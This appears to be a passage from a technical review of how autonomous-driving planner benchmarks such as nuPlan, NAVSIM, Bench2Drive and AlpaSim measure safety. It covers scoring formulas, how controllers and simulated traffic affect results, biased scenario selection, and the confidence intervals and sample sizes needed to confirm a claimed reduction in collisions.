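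The score also depends on progress, which the event count leaves out. PDM-Closed lost 7.5 points out of 100 in replayed traffic. Based on nuPlan's weights, slow progress accounted for up to 2.6 of those points, near collisions for up to 2.2, collisions for about 2 and motion limits for up to 0.6. The planner could gain more points by driving further in each scenario than by avoiding every collision.

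### Collisions per drive and per kilometre

A count also needs a denominator. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, describe a system called CLRE that corrects the paths of an existing planner. It works in four steps:

1. It adjusts the planner's path to make more progress and keep further away from other road users, starting from several different manoeuvres to get several candidates.
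2. It moves the car's bounding box along each candidate and discards any that comes within 5 cm of another road user's predicted position.
3. It picks the best remaining candidate, or follows the middle of the route if none remains.
4. It limits the car's speed using a forward radar and brakes fully if TTC stays too short.

In a test of CLRE with VAD, a camera-based planner, on Bench2Drive's 220 routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, or 17%. Collisions per kilometre fell from 8.19 to 5.62, or 31%. The rate fell more than the count because the car drove further, about 17.3 kilometres instead of 14.3.

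The rate per kilometre would be fairer if collisions were equally likely everywhere on the road, since a planner should not look worse for driving further. But each Bench2Drive route contains one deliberately difficult situation. A car that stalls before reaching it avoids the danger, and a car that continues past it lowers its rate per kilometre just by driving an extra easy kilometre. Collisions per difficult situation reached would be a better measure than either figure, but Hu and colleagues do not report it.

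Their tests on the first 36 routes show why this matters. They removed either the part of CLRE that rewards progress or the check for predicted overlaps:

| Version | Collisions | Collisions per km | Route completion | Routes completed | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CLRE | 10 | 3.18 | 75.2% | 22 | 63.6 |
| Without the reward for progress | 2 | 0.79 | 57.6% | 15 | 53.1 |
| Without the overlap check | 17 | 5.40 | 74.4% | 20 | 58.3 |

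Without the reward for progress, CLRE had 80% fewer collisions but finished fewer than half of its routes. It also drove about 20% less distance, and its average speed fell from 2.43 to 1.64 m/s. Collisions per kilometre still fell by 75%, so dividing by distance hardly changes the result, and this version looks by far the safest if only collisions are counted. However, Hu and colleagues warn that stalled cars may never have reached the places where conflicts occur.

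The effect of the overlap check is easier to interpret because the cars drove almost the same distance with and without it. The rise from 10 to 17 collisions therefore can't come from extra driving.

The problem is milder when CLRE is used with another planner, DriveTransformer. Collisions fell from 20 to 5 on eleven routes, but average route completion also fell, from 85% to 71%. Collisions divided by route completion still fell by about 70%, so less driving explains little of the improvement unless the undriven stretches were the dangerous ones.

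A planner can raise its Driving Score by driving further as well as by committing fewer infractions. CLRE raised VAD's score by 32%, from 42.3 to 55.9. The average score equals average route completion times an average penalty factor that gives more weight to longer drives. Route completion rose from 55.7% to 71.5%, while the penalty factor rose only from 0.76 to 0.78. About nine tenths of the improvement came from driving further, and about a tenth from committing fewer infractions for the distance driven. The 32% increase is therefore not all a gain in safety, although driving further is still a real improvement because the original planner often stalled.

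In nuPlan every scenario lasts fifteen seconds, so a rate per scenario is also a rate per unit of driving time. This rate still favours a slow planner, which covers less road and encounters fewer conflicts.

### The same paths under a new formula

Rescoring the same planner paths with a different formula separates the effect of the formula from the effect of the driving. *When the Score Becomes the Target* does this with NAVSIM's two formulas. The table shows how many points, out of 100, each newer or optimised version of a planner gained over its starting point.

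| Planner | Compared versions | Gain in PDMS | Gain in EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoRD | Before and after reinforcement learning | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| ReCogDrive-2B | Before and after reinforcement learning | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | Before and after reinforcement learning | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | First and second version | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-Drive | Before and after reinforcement learning | 2.6 | 1.9 |
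| GTRS-Dense | Learning from human drivers and learning from scores | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| DrivoR | Without and with TOAD's search for better paths | 0.1 | −0.3 |

All seven gains shrink under the newer formula, EPDMS, and one becomes a loss. DiffusionDrive's second version leads its first by 2.9 points on PDMS but by only 0.3 on EPDMS, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The second version ranks third among the 17 planner versions tested on PDMS and seventh on EPDMS.

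The second version of DiffusionDrive did worse on the measures that only EPDMS includes. Its driving direction score fell from 99.4 to 98.5, its lane keeping score fell from 86.0 to 84.0, and it failed the history check more often. As with ReCogDrive, these declines came with reinforcement learning.

The comparison shows that most of DiffusionDrive's improvement depends on leaving lane keeping and smoothness out of the score. NoRD's improvement is more convincing because it is nearly the same under both formulas. EPDMS may not measure safety any better, though, since lane keeping and smoothness may have little to do with crashes, and nobody has shown that either formula predicts crashes.

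Gates can also make individual marks misleading. In NAVSIM, a drive that fails a gate gets no marks for progress either. The average progress mark is therefore the share of drives that pass the gates multiplied by the average progress of those drives:

average progress = share that passes × progress of those that pass

After reinforcement learning, NoRD passed the gates in about 11 percentage points more scenes. Its progress mark also rose, although progress in the drives that passed was almost unchanged and its planned paths were slower and shorter. The higher mark therefore does not mean that NoRD learned to drive further.

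### Success rates

Peng and colleagues' nuPlan-R benchmark reports two simpler measures alongside nuPlan's score. The Success Rate is the share of scenarios with a score above zero, so it measures how often a planner avoids failing any gate completely. The All-Core Pass Rate is the share in which every main metric scores above 0.5. A drive with a single instance of braking too hard counts toward the Success Rate but not the All-Core Pass Rate.

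The measures rank planners differently. The table shows results from a set of difficult scenarios in which a neural network controls the traffic. The last column, calculated from the first two, is the average score of the drives that did not score zero.

| Planner | CLS | Success Rate | All-Core Pass Rate | Average score of successful drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drives | 85.9 | 91.5% | 78.7% | 93.8 |
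| Diffusion Planner | 75.7 | 84.2% | 64.7% | 89.9 |
| PlanTF | 73.4 | 79.4% | 67.3% | 92.4 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 67.4 | 80.2% | 47.1% | 84.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.3 | 80.9% | 46.7% | 83.2 |

PlanTF scores six points higher than PDM-Closed on CLS but has slightly more complete failures. Its advantage comes entirely from successful drives, where it loses fewer points for near collisions, harsh movement, speeding or slow progress. A buyer who mainly wants to avoid the worst failures would have no reason to prefer PlanTF, although the gap in Success Rate is only about four scenarios.

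A planner that hits a cyclist and one that hardly moves both score zero on the Success Rate, so it measures robustness more than safety. The All-Core Pass Rate is so strict that the recorded human drives fail it in about a fifth of these scenarios, partly because the recorded path cannot respond to the simulated traffic.

### One number or several

The best argument for a single score is that driving involves trade-offs. A planner can avoid every collision by not moving, and a score that includes progress stops such a planner from ranking first. A single score also fixes in advance how much each event matters. With five separate counts, researchers can emphasise whichever one improved, and at least one will often improve by chance.

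But a fixed formula makes sense only if its weights are reasonable, and nobody derived these weights from the harm that the events cause. In nuPlan, a planner that has three more near collisions and one fewer collision with a pedestrian ends up with almost the same average score. Some people would consider that planner clearly better, while others might worry that its near collisions will turn into crashes on a real road. Both groups get the same score, and it is hard for people who would weight the events differently to work out their own ranking from the total.

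Averages also hide where a planner fails. Karnchanachari and colleagues tested a simple lane-following planner in replayed traffic. It scored 0.73 out of 1 overall and 0.99 behind long vehicles, but only 0.30 when a pedestrian was waiting to cross. They found that nuPlan's measures reward cautious driving and called for measures designed for specific types of scenario.

Pass-or-fail marks lose further information within each scenario. DiffusionDrive's second version generates many candidate paths for each scene. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, *When the Score Becomes the Target* found several candidates that tied for the highest PDMS but wobbled by different amounts, so PDMS could not be used to pick the steadiest one.

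Separate counts avoid these problems, but they are meaningful only alongside the number of drives, the distance covered and the share of the route completed, as the test of CLRE without its reward for progress shows. CARLA's leaderboard combines the two approaches, ranking planners by Driving Score but also reporting route completion, the penalty factor and the number of each type of infraction per kilometre.

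A percentage fall in "dangerous events" merges events of very different severity, as a single score does. It also ignores progress, as a separate count does, so a planner can improve its result by driving less. Merged counts are useful mainly when each type of event is too rare to compare by itself. Even then, researchers should publish the separate numbers, including how many drives contained more than one event. For LLM-Assist, a few more numbers would have let readers confirm or correct the 11%.

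## How execution, simulated traffic and chance affect a measured reduction

Two tests can use the same planners, scenes and definition of a road departure and still lead to different conclusions about whether a planner has become safer. The result also depends on how the simulator turns plans into motion, how other road users behave, which scenarios the researchers choose, and chance.

### From a plan to the car's motion

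Most simulators pass the planner's path to a tracker, and the car's actual motion may fall short of the plan. Others use direct playback, which gives the car exactly the planned position and speed at each step. Under playback, a car can follow a plan to gain 5 m/s in half a second, which no ordinary car can do.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* compares the two methods in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders camera images from wherever the car goes. The test used 288 four-second scenes with replayed traffic and a new plan every half second. Both methods used the same scoring rules and the same first plan from each planner. The table shows the average PDM Score, out of 100, before and after reinforcement learning or, for TOAD, without and with its search for better paths.

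| Planner | Tracker: before | Tracker: after | Change | Playback: before | Playback: after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 58.0 | 79.8 | +21.8 | 68.8 | 45.2 | −23.6 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 62.8 | 78.6 | +15.8 | 69.0 | 49.0 | −20.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 | 83.4 | +13.6 | 78.7 | 39.8 | −38.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 | 64.8 | +18.6 | 51.6 | 67.2 | +15.6 |
| TOAD | 84.3 | 91.6 | +7.3 | 76.1 | 85.4 | +9.3 |

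Qwen-Drive's road departures fell 59% with the tracker, from 66 scenes to 27, but rose from 26 to 111 under playback. Its average mark for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 95 to 98 with the tracker and fell from 96 to 75 under playback. Both ReCogDrive models also improved with the tracker and worsened under playback, while NoRD and TOAD improved under both methods.

Repeated replanning may explain part of the reversal, although the study does not establish the cause. When the researchers had the simulator follow Qwen-Drive's first plan to the end, the trained version's score differed by only 0.5 points between playback and the tracker. In the playback runs, 83% of its plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But after half a second the planner made a new plan, which usually set a higher speed than the old plan had for the same moment. The difference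 averaged 2.2 m/s under playback and 0.6 m/s with the tracker. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

The tracker is the more realistic of the two methods, because a real car can't jump to a requested speed. However, a planner that is safe only because one tracker smooths its plans may not be safe in a car with a different controller. NoRD chooses from a fixed set of human paths, and TOAD's search penalises straying from the original plan. This may explain why their gains held, but nobody has tested it. The tests used scenes in which another planner had failed, so such reversals may be less common in ordinary driving.

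Some planners come with their own software between the plan and the tracker. Gao and colleagues added a layer to Lao Siji that sets the car's speed from the planned path and the distance to the car ahead. Lao Siji scored 0.908 out of 1 in AlpaSim with this layer and 0.785 without it. Without the layer, the car spun in 32 of 433 scenes because the tracker steered to make up for insufficient braking. Lao Siji had about half as many at-fault collisions and road departures as py123d_garage, a planner that the contest's organisers trained in the same simulator. But when both planners' plans went straight to the tracker, their scores were nearly equal (0.785 and 0.774). Lao Siji's lower failure count is therefore a result of the whole system, especially the rule that limits its speed behind other cars.

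### When the controller steers for the planner

Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides the planner's steering. It calculates one steering angle towards a point about 4 metres along the planner's path and another towards the next target point on the route. It uses the route's angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off course. This is meant to steady the car on straight roads, but Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that the controller overrode the planner in more than half of all frames in some scenarios. The override can hide a planner's steering errors and can also cancel a swerve around an obstacle.

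Switching off the substitution on ten routes cut UniAD's Driving Score from 53.42 to 19.76 and the number of routes it completed successfully from three to none. VAD's score hardly changed (52.37 before and 52.49 after). A dummy planner that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 m/s and steered towards the target points scored 48.57 under the default rules. Neither UniAD nor VAD scored much higher than that with the controller's help.

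Ten routes are too few to measure the gap between the two planners. After a further correction to the target points, VAD led UniAD by 33 points on these routes, but it led by only 9 points on all 220 routes, also with corrected navigation.

### The same planner in different traffic

Peng and colleagues ran Diffusion Planner, a neural network that refines random noise into a path, through the same difficult nuPlan scenarios with different kinds of traffic. Its collision rate was 1.53% in replayed traffic, 2.33% with cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and 1.45% with cars controlled by their own neural network. Replacing the IDM cars with the network-controlled cars cut the collision rate by 38% without any change to the planner. If these rates are shares of scenarios, that is a drop from about six collisions to four, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

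The direction of the difference makes sense, though, because IDM cars react only to what is ahead of them. At a junction, an IDM car may drive into the path of an ego vehicle that a human driver would have steered around or let through.

Traffic can also change which of two planners looks better, as Peng and colleagues' average nuPlan scores show:

| Scenarios and traffic | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner |
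|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios, IDM traffic | 91.6 | 83.2 |
| Random scenarios, neural-network traffic | 90.6 | 88.5 |
| Difficult scenarios, IDM traffic | 75.2 | 68.8 |
| Difficult scenarios, neural-network traffic | 67.3 | 75.7 |

PDM-Closed leads in three of the four tests, but Diffusion Planner leads by more than eight points when the scenarios are difficult and a neural network controls the traffic. Peng and colleagues argue that IDM traffic favours PDM-Closed, which is based on IDM. Their own traffic may similarly favour Diffusion Planner, because the traffic model and the planner both learned from recorded human driving and use a similar type of network. PlanTF, a planner with a different design, gained even more when the traffic changed from IDM to the neural network (from 60.3 to 73.4 on the difficult scenarios), so similar design can't fully explain the gains.

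Log replay favours planners that keep to the human driver's timing. In Gao and colleagues' tests, Lao Siji caused 44 front collisions over three sets of runs. Of the 35 in which they could compare its timing with the human driver's, it was ahead in 31, typically by two seconds. A car that arrives two seconds early at a junction meets traffic that the human driver had waited for or never encountered. If it sets off late, the replayed car behind may hit it. A planner can therefore reduce its simulated collisions by matching the recorded timing more closely, even if its own timing would have been just as safe on a real road.

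### Choosing the scenarios

The choice of scenarios can matter more than any of these settings. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on 100 new CARLA routes with roadworks, pedestrians who run into the road, and people hidden behind buses or buildings. It kept Bench2Drive's scoring rules and used towns in which the planners had trained. LEAD, which uses cameras, laser scanners and radar, had a published Driving Score of 94.70 on Bench2Drive but scored 39.95 on the new routes. SimLingo, which uses only cameras, fell from 85.07 to 41.00.

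The two planners were almost equal overall, but not on each type of route. The collision columns show the number of routes with at least one collision, calculated from Sahu and colleagues' percentages.

| Type of route | Routes | LEAD: collisions | SimLingo: collisions | LEAD: Driving Score | SimLingo: Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 75 | 27 | 34 | 39.1 | 33.3 |
| Pedestrians running into the road | 10 | 7 | 5 | 40.6 | 55.8 |
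| Hidden road users | 15 | 9 | 6 | 43.7 | 69.7 |
| All | 100 | 43 | 45 | 40.0 | 41.0 |

LEAD had slightly fewer collisions in total because three quarters of the routes contained roadworks. If the three types had equal weight, LEAD's collision rate would be 55% and SimLingo's 45%. Either weighting would be correct only if it matched how often cars meet these situations on real roads and how badly people get hurt in them. The last two types also have so few routes that SimLingo's advantage would disappear if two or three runs had ended differently.

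Some of the new scenarios may be too hard for any driver. In one, a child runs across the road on a stormy night. The child became visible to SimLingo 0.65 seconds before the impact, while the careful human driver in Tran and colleagues' model needs 1.15 seconds just to apply the brakes. LEAD approached more slowly and had 1.2 seconds, but it alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 21 km/h.

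### Testing only where the old planner crashed

Researchers sometimes choose scenarios because an existing planner fails in them. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) added a safety filter to Diffusion Planner. As the planner refines its path, the filter repeatedly corrects the car's speed along the path to keep the car from getting too close to others. Ku and Lyu tested the filter on all 68 scenarios in which Diffusion Planner collided, out of a standard nuPlan set of about 1,100. The filter lowered the collision rate in these scenarios from 100% to 10.29%, or seven collisions.

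If the original planner collides in every scenario in the set, adding the filter can only lower the collision count or leave it unchanged. The set excludes scenarios that the original planner completes without a collision, so the count misses any collisions the filter causes in them, for example by braking in the middle of a junction.

Ku and Lyu do not report a collision rate for the full set, but their overall scores allow a partial check. The average nuPlan score on the full set rose from 0.83 to 0.88, a total gain equal to about 56 perfect scores. The 68 selected scenarios, whose average rose from 0 to 0.59, account for about 40 of these. The remaining scenarios therefore seem to have improved slightly on balance, so the filter probably didn't cause many new crashes. The estimate is rough because the scores are rounded, and better progress could offset some extra collisions in the average.

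Retesting a planner only on scenarios where it crashed before also exaggerates improvement when outcomes vary from run to run. Suppose a planner always crashes in 40 of 1,000 scenarios and crashes half the time in another 60. A first run produces about 70 crashes. Rerunning the unchanged planner on just those 70 scenarios would produce about 55 crashes, a fall of 21%. Rerunning it on all 1,000 would again produce about 70.

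This effect can't explain most of PC-Diffuser's improvement. Ku and Lyu tried five other ways to make the same planner safer, and collision rates on the selected scenarios were still 74% to 89%. If luck alone could prevent most of the collisions, these methods should have done much better. It is fair to conclude that the filter prevents most of the original planner's collisions, and much more reliably than the alternatives, but not that it reduces collisions in general by 90%.

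This is less of a problem with the 288 WorldEngine scenes. They come from the failures of a planner that the study did not test, so each tested planner could have more or fewer failures after training.

### How large a change luck can produce

*FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up Alpamayo 1.5, a ten-billion-parameter planner that describes the scene in words before choosing a path. It cuts the time for one plan from 717 to 151 milliseconds, partly by reusing earlier calculations and storing numbers less precisely. The paper tests both versions on 100 clips in AlpaSim to check that the faster one still drives well.

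A 95% confidence interval gives an idea of how much chance could affect such a comparison. A method for calculating these intervals should produce ones that contain the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For two planners with event rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ in *n* scenarios each, an approximate interval for the change is

(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

| Clips with at least one event | Original | Faster version | Change | 95% interval for the change |
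|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 19% | 15% | −4 points | −14 to +6 points |
| Road departure | 41% | 32% | −9 points | −22 to +4 points |
| Wrong lane | 45% | 51% | +6 points | −8 to +20 points |

All three intervals include zero, so the results are consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion that the speed-up does not compromise safety, but also with six more collisions per 100 clips. Li and colleagues don't give intervals or say how many times they ran each clip. The calculation here assumes one run per clip, and more runs would narrow the intervals somewhat.

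The percentages also show how the choice of events affects a headline. Collisions and road departures together fall from 60 to 47, or 22%. With the wrong-lane events included, the total falls from 105 to 98, or 7%. (A clip with two kinds of event counts twice in these totals.)

### Comparing planners scenario by scenario

The intervals in the table treat the two groups of clips as unrelated, although both versions drove the same 100 clips. A paired test uses this fact. Scenarios in which both planners crash, or neither does, give no information about which is safer. Only two numbers matter:

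- *b*, the number of scenarios in which only the old planner crashes
- *c*, the number in which only the new planner crashes

If the planners are equally safe, each of these *b* + *c* scenarios is like a fair coin toss. McNemar's test calculates the *p*-value, which is the probability that such tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Researchers conventionally treat a difference as significant if the *p*-value is below 0.05. When *b* + *c* is large, this is roughly the same as requiring |*b* − *c*| / √(*b* + *c*) to be more than 1.96.

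Li and colleagues don't report *b* and *c*, but if each clip ran once, their totals give *b* − *c* = 4 for collisions. The *p*-value is lowest if four clips improved and none got worse. Even then it is 0.125, so the fall in collisions can't be statistically significant.

The fall in road departures could be statistically significant, depending on how many clips changed. It is significant if 13 clips improved and 4 got worse, but not if 14 improved and 5 got worse. When Hiratsuka and colleagues repeated their AlpaSim test on different hardware without changing the planner, about a quarter of the scenes scored differently. More than 17 changes in 100 clips would therefore not be surprising, and the fall would then not be significant. The rise in wrong-lane driving is significant only if six clips got worse and none improved.

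LLM-Assist's reduction of three collisions in about 1,100 scenarios also can't pass this test, because the *p*-value would be 0.25 even if three scenarios improved and none had a new crash. With Hiratsuka and colleagues' emergency brake, at-fault collisions disappeared from 26 scenes and appeared in only 3, so that reduction passes easily.

Researchers often use a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between planners' average scores. They draw scenarios at random from the test set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until they have a new set of the same size. They calculate the difference on this set, repeat the process a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

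Scenes from the same recording may share a road, weather and traffic, so they aren't fully independent. *When the Score Becomes the Target* therefore also computes intervals by drawing whole recordings instead of single scenes. For the fall in the smaller ReCogDrive model's direction score on NAVSIM, this widens the interval about threefold, from 1.1–1.5 points to 0.8–2.1 points. The test's roughly 12,000 scenes thus measure this fall about as precisely as little more than a thousand independent scenes would.

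### Repeated runs

A single run can give a misleading picture of how a planner handles a scenario. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on turns at junctions in HUGSIM, with eight slightly different starts for each turn. The starts differed by half a metre to the side, 3 degrees in heading, 1 m/s in speed or 15 metres in distance from the junction. For most planners, 23% to 41% of turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others, while for AutoVLA the figure was 69%.

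The car's heading as it enters a junction also matters. In one experiment, researchers took 27 turns that their own planner had completed and rotated the car 4 degrees towards the inside of the turn as it entered the junction. Five of the turns then failed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways had almost no effect. In a benchmark with one start per scenario, a planner therefore sometimes passes or fails because of an arbitrary detail of that start.

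Repeated runs reduce this kind of noise, but they don't replace additional scenarios. Suppose a planner crashes half the time in 30 of 100 scenarios and never in the others, so its true crash rate on such scenarios is 15%. One run of each gives an estimate with a standard error (a typical error due to chance) of 3.6 percentage points. Ten runs of each reduce it to 2.4 points. Most of the remaining error comes from the choice of scenarios, which more runs can't change. Treating the runs as 1,000 independent scenarios would give a standard error of 1.1 points, which is much too low.

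Learned planners also vary between training runs, because their starting weights and the order of training examples are random. In their Lao Siji tests, Gao and colleagues trained the final version three times and got scores of 0.908, 0.912 and 0.902. They treated a difference between two versions as real only if it exceeded 0.020 with three training runs each, or 0.034 with one. Across all the training variants in their main comparisons, at-fault front collisions ranged from 12 to 18 in 433 scenes, so a researcher could report a one-third reduction by choosing which two variants to compare.

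### How many scenarios a comparison needs

A planner that has no collisions in a test may still have a true collision rate above zero. If the rate is *p*, the chance of no collisions in *n* independent scenarios is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3/*n* is an approximate upper bound on the rate at 95% confidence. The bound is 3% after 100 scenarios without a collision and 0.27% after 1,114.

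By the same rule, a planner would need to drive about a million miles without a crash to show that it is no worse than an average human driver, who has about three crashes in that distance. That is eight million fifteen-second scenarios at 30 mph, and they would have to be as varied and difficult as real driving.

Comparing two planners with similar collision rates also takes many scenarios. For a test that has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the number of scenarios that each planner needs is about

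*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor of 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The table assumes that the two planners drive different scenarios.

| Event rates to tell apart | Relative reduction | Scenarios per planner |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% and 1.8% | 10% | 73,000 |
| 7.0% and 6.3% | 10% | 20,000 |
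| 2.0% and 1.0% | 50% | 2,300 |
| 19% and 15% | 21% | 1,400 |
| 41% and 32% | 22% | 450 |

A good nuPlan planner causes a collision in about 2% of scenarios. Confirming a 10% reduction in that rate therefore takes 73,000 scenarios per planner, or about 300 hours of driving, while the standard test set has less than five hours. Near collisions occur in about 7% of scenarios, so confirming the same relative reduction takes about a quarter as many scenarios. Confirming FlashDrive's fall in collisions, if it is real, would take about 1,400 clips, 14 times as many as Li and colleagues used.

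Pairing can reduce these numbers considerably. If both planners drive the same scenarios and *d* is the share in which exactly one of them crashes, the comparison needs about 7.85 × *d* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² scenarios. For crash rates of 2.0% and 1.8%, that is 19,600 scenarios if *d* is 1%. If the new planner prevents some crashes and causes no new ones, *d* is 0.2% and 3,900 scenarios are enough. Pairing helps most with a small change to an existing planner, such as an added safety check, because most drives stay the same. It helps less when the two planners have completely different designs, because they often crash in different scenarios.

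### Checking a claimed reduction

To check a claim that a planner has fewer dangerous events, a reader needs the definition of each event and several facts about the test:

- how the simulator or controller turned plans into motion, and whether this was the same for both planners
- whether the traffic was replayed or reactive, and which program controlled it
- a list of the scenarios and the rule for choosing them, including whether anyone chose them after seeing a planner fail
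- the number of runs per scenario and of training runs per planner, and what happened to runs that crashed or timed out
- for each type of event, the number of scenarios in which only the old planner had the event, only the new one, both, and neither
- the distance driven or the share of the route completed, so that a planner can't gain by stopping
- an interval for the change, and whether it treats scenarios from the same recording as independent

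Most of this fits in a small table and a paragraph. Readers could have used the four counts for collisions and road departures in FlashDrive's test to determine whether each change was significant. A file with one line per scenario would be even better, because readers could apply their own thresholds and weights.

Gao and colleagues' Lao Siji paper comes close to this standard. It reports paired intervals, the number of scenes, the smallest difference the test can detect and the causes of failure, and it lists changes that did not help. It also states that the 433 test scenes were used to choose the training method, speed rules and final version. Scores on scenes used this way tend to be slightly too high, so the paper also reports Lao Siji's third place on the contest's private test.
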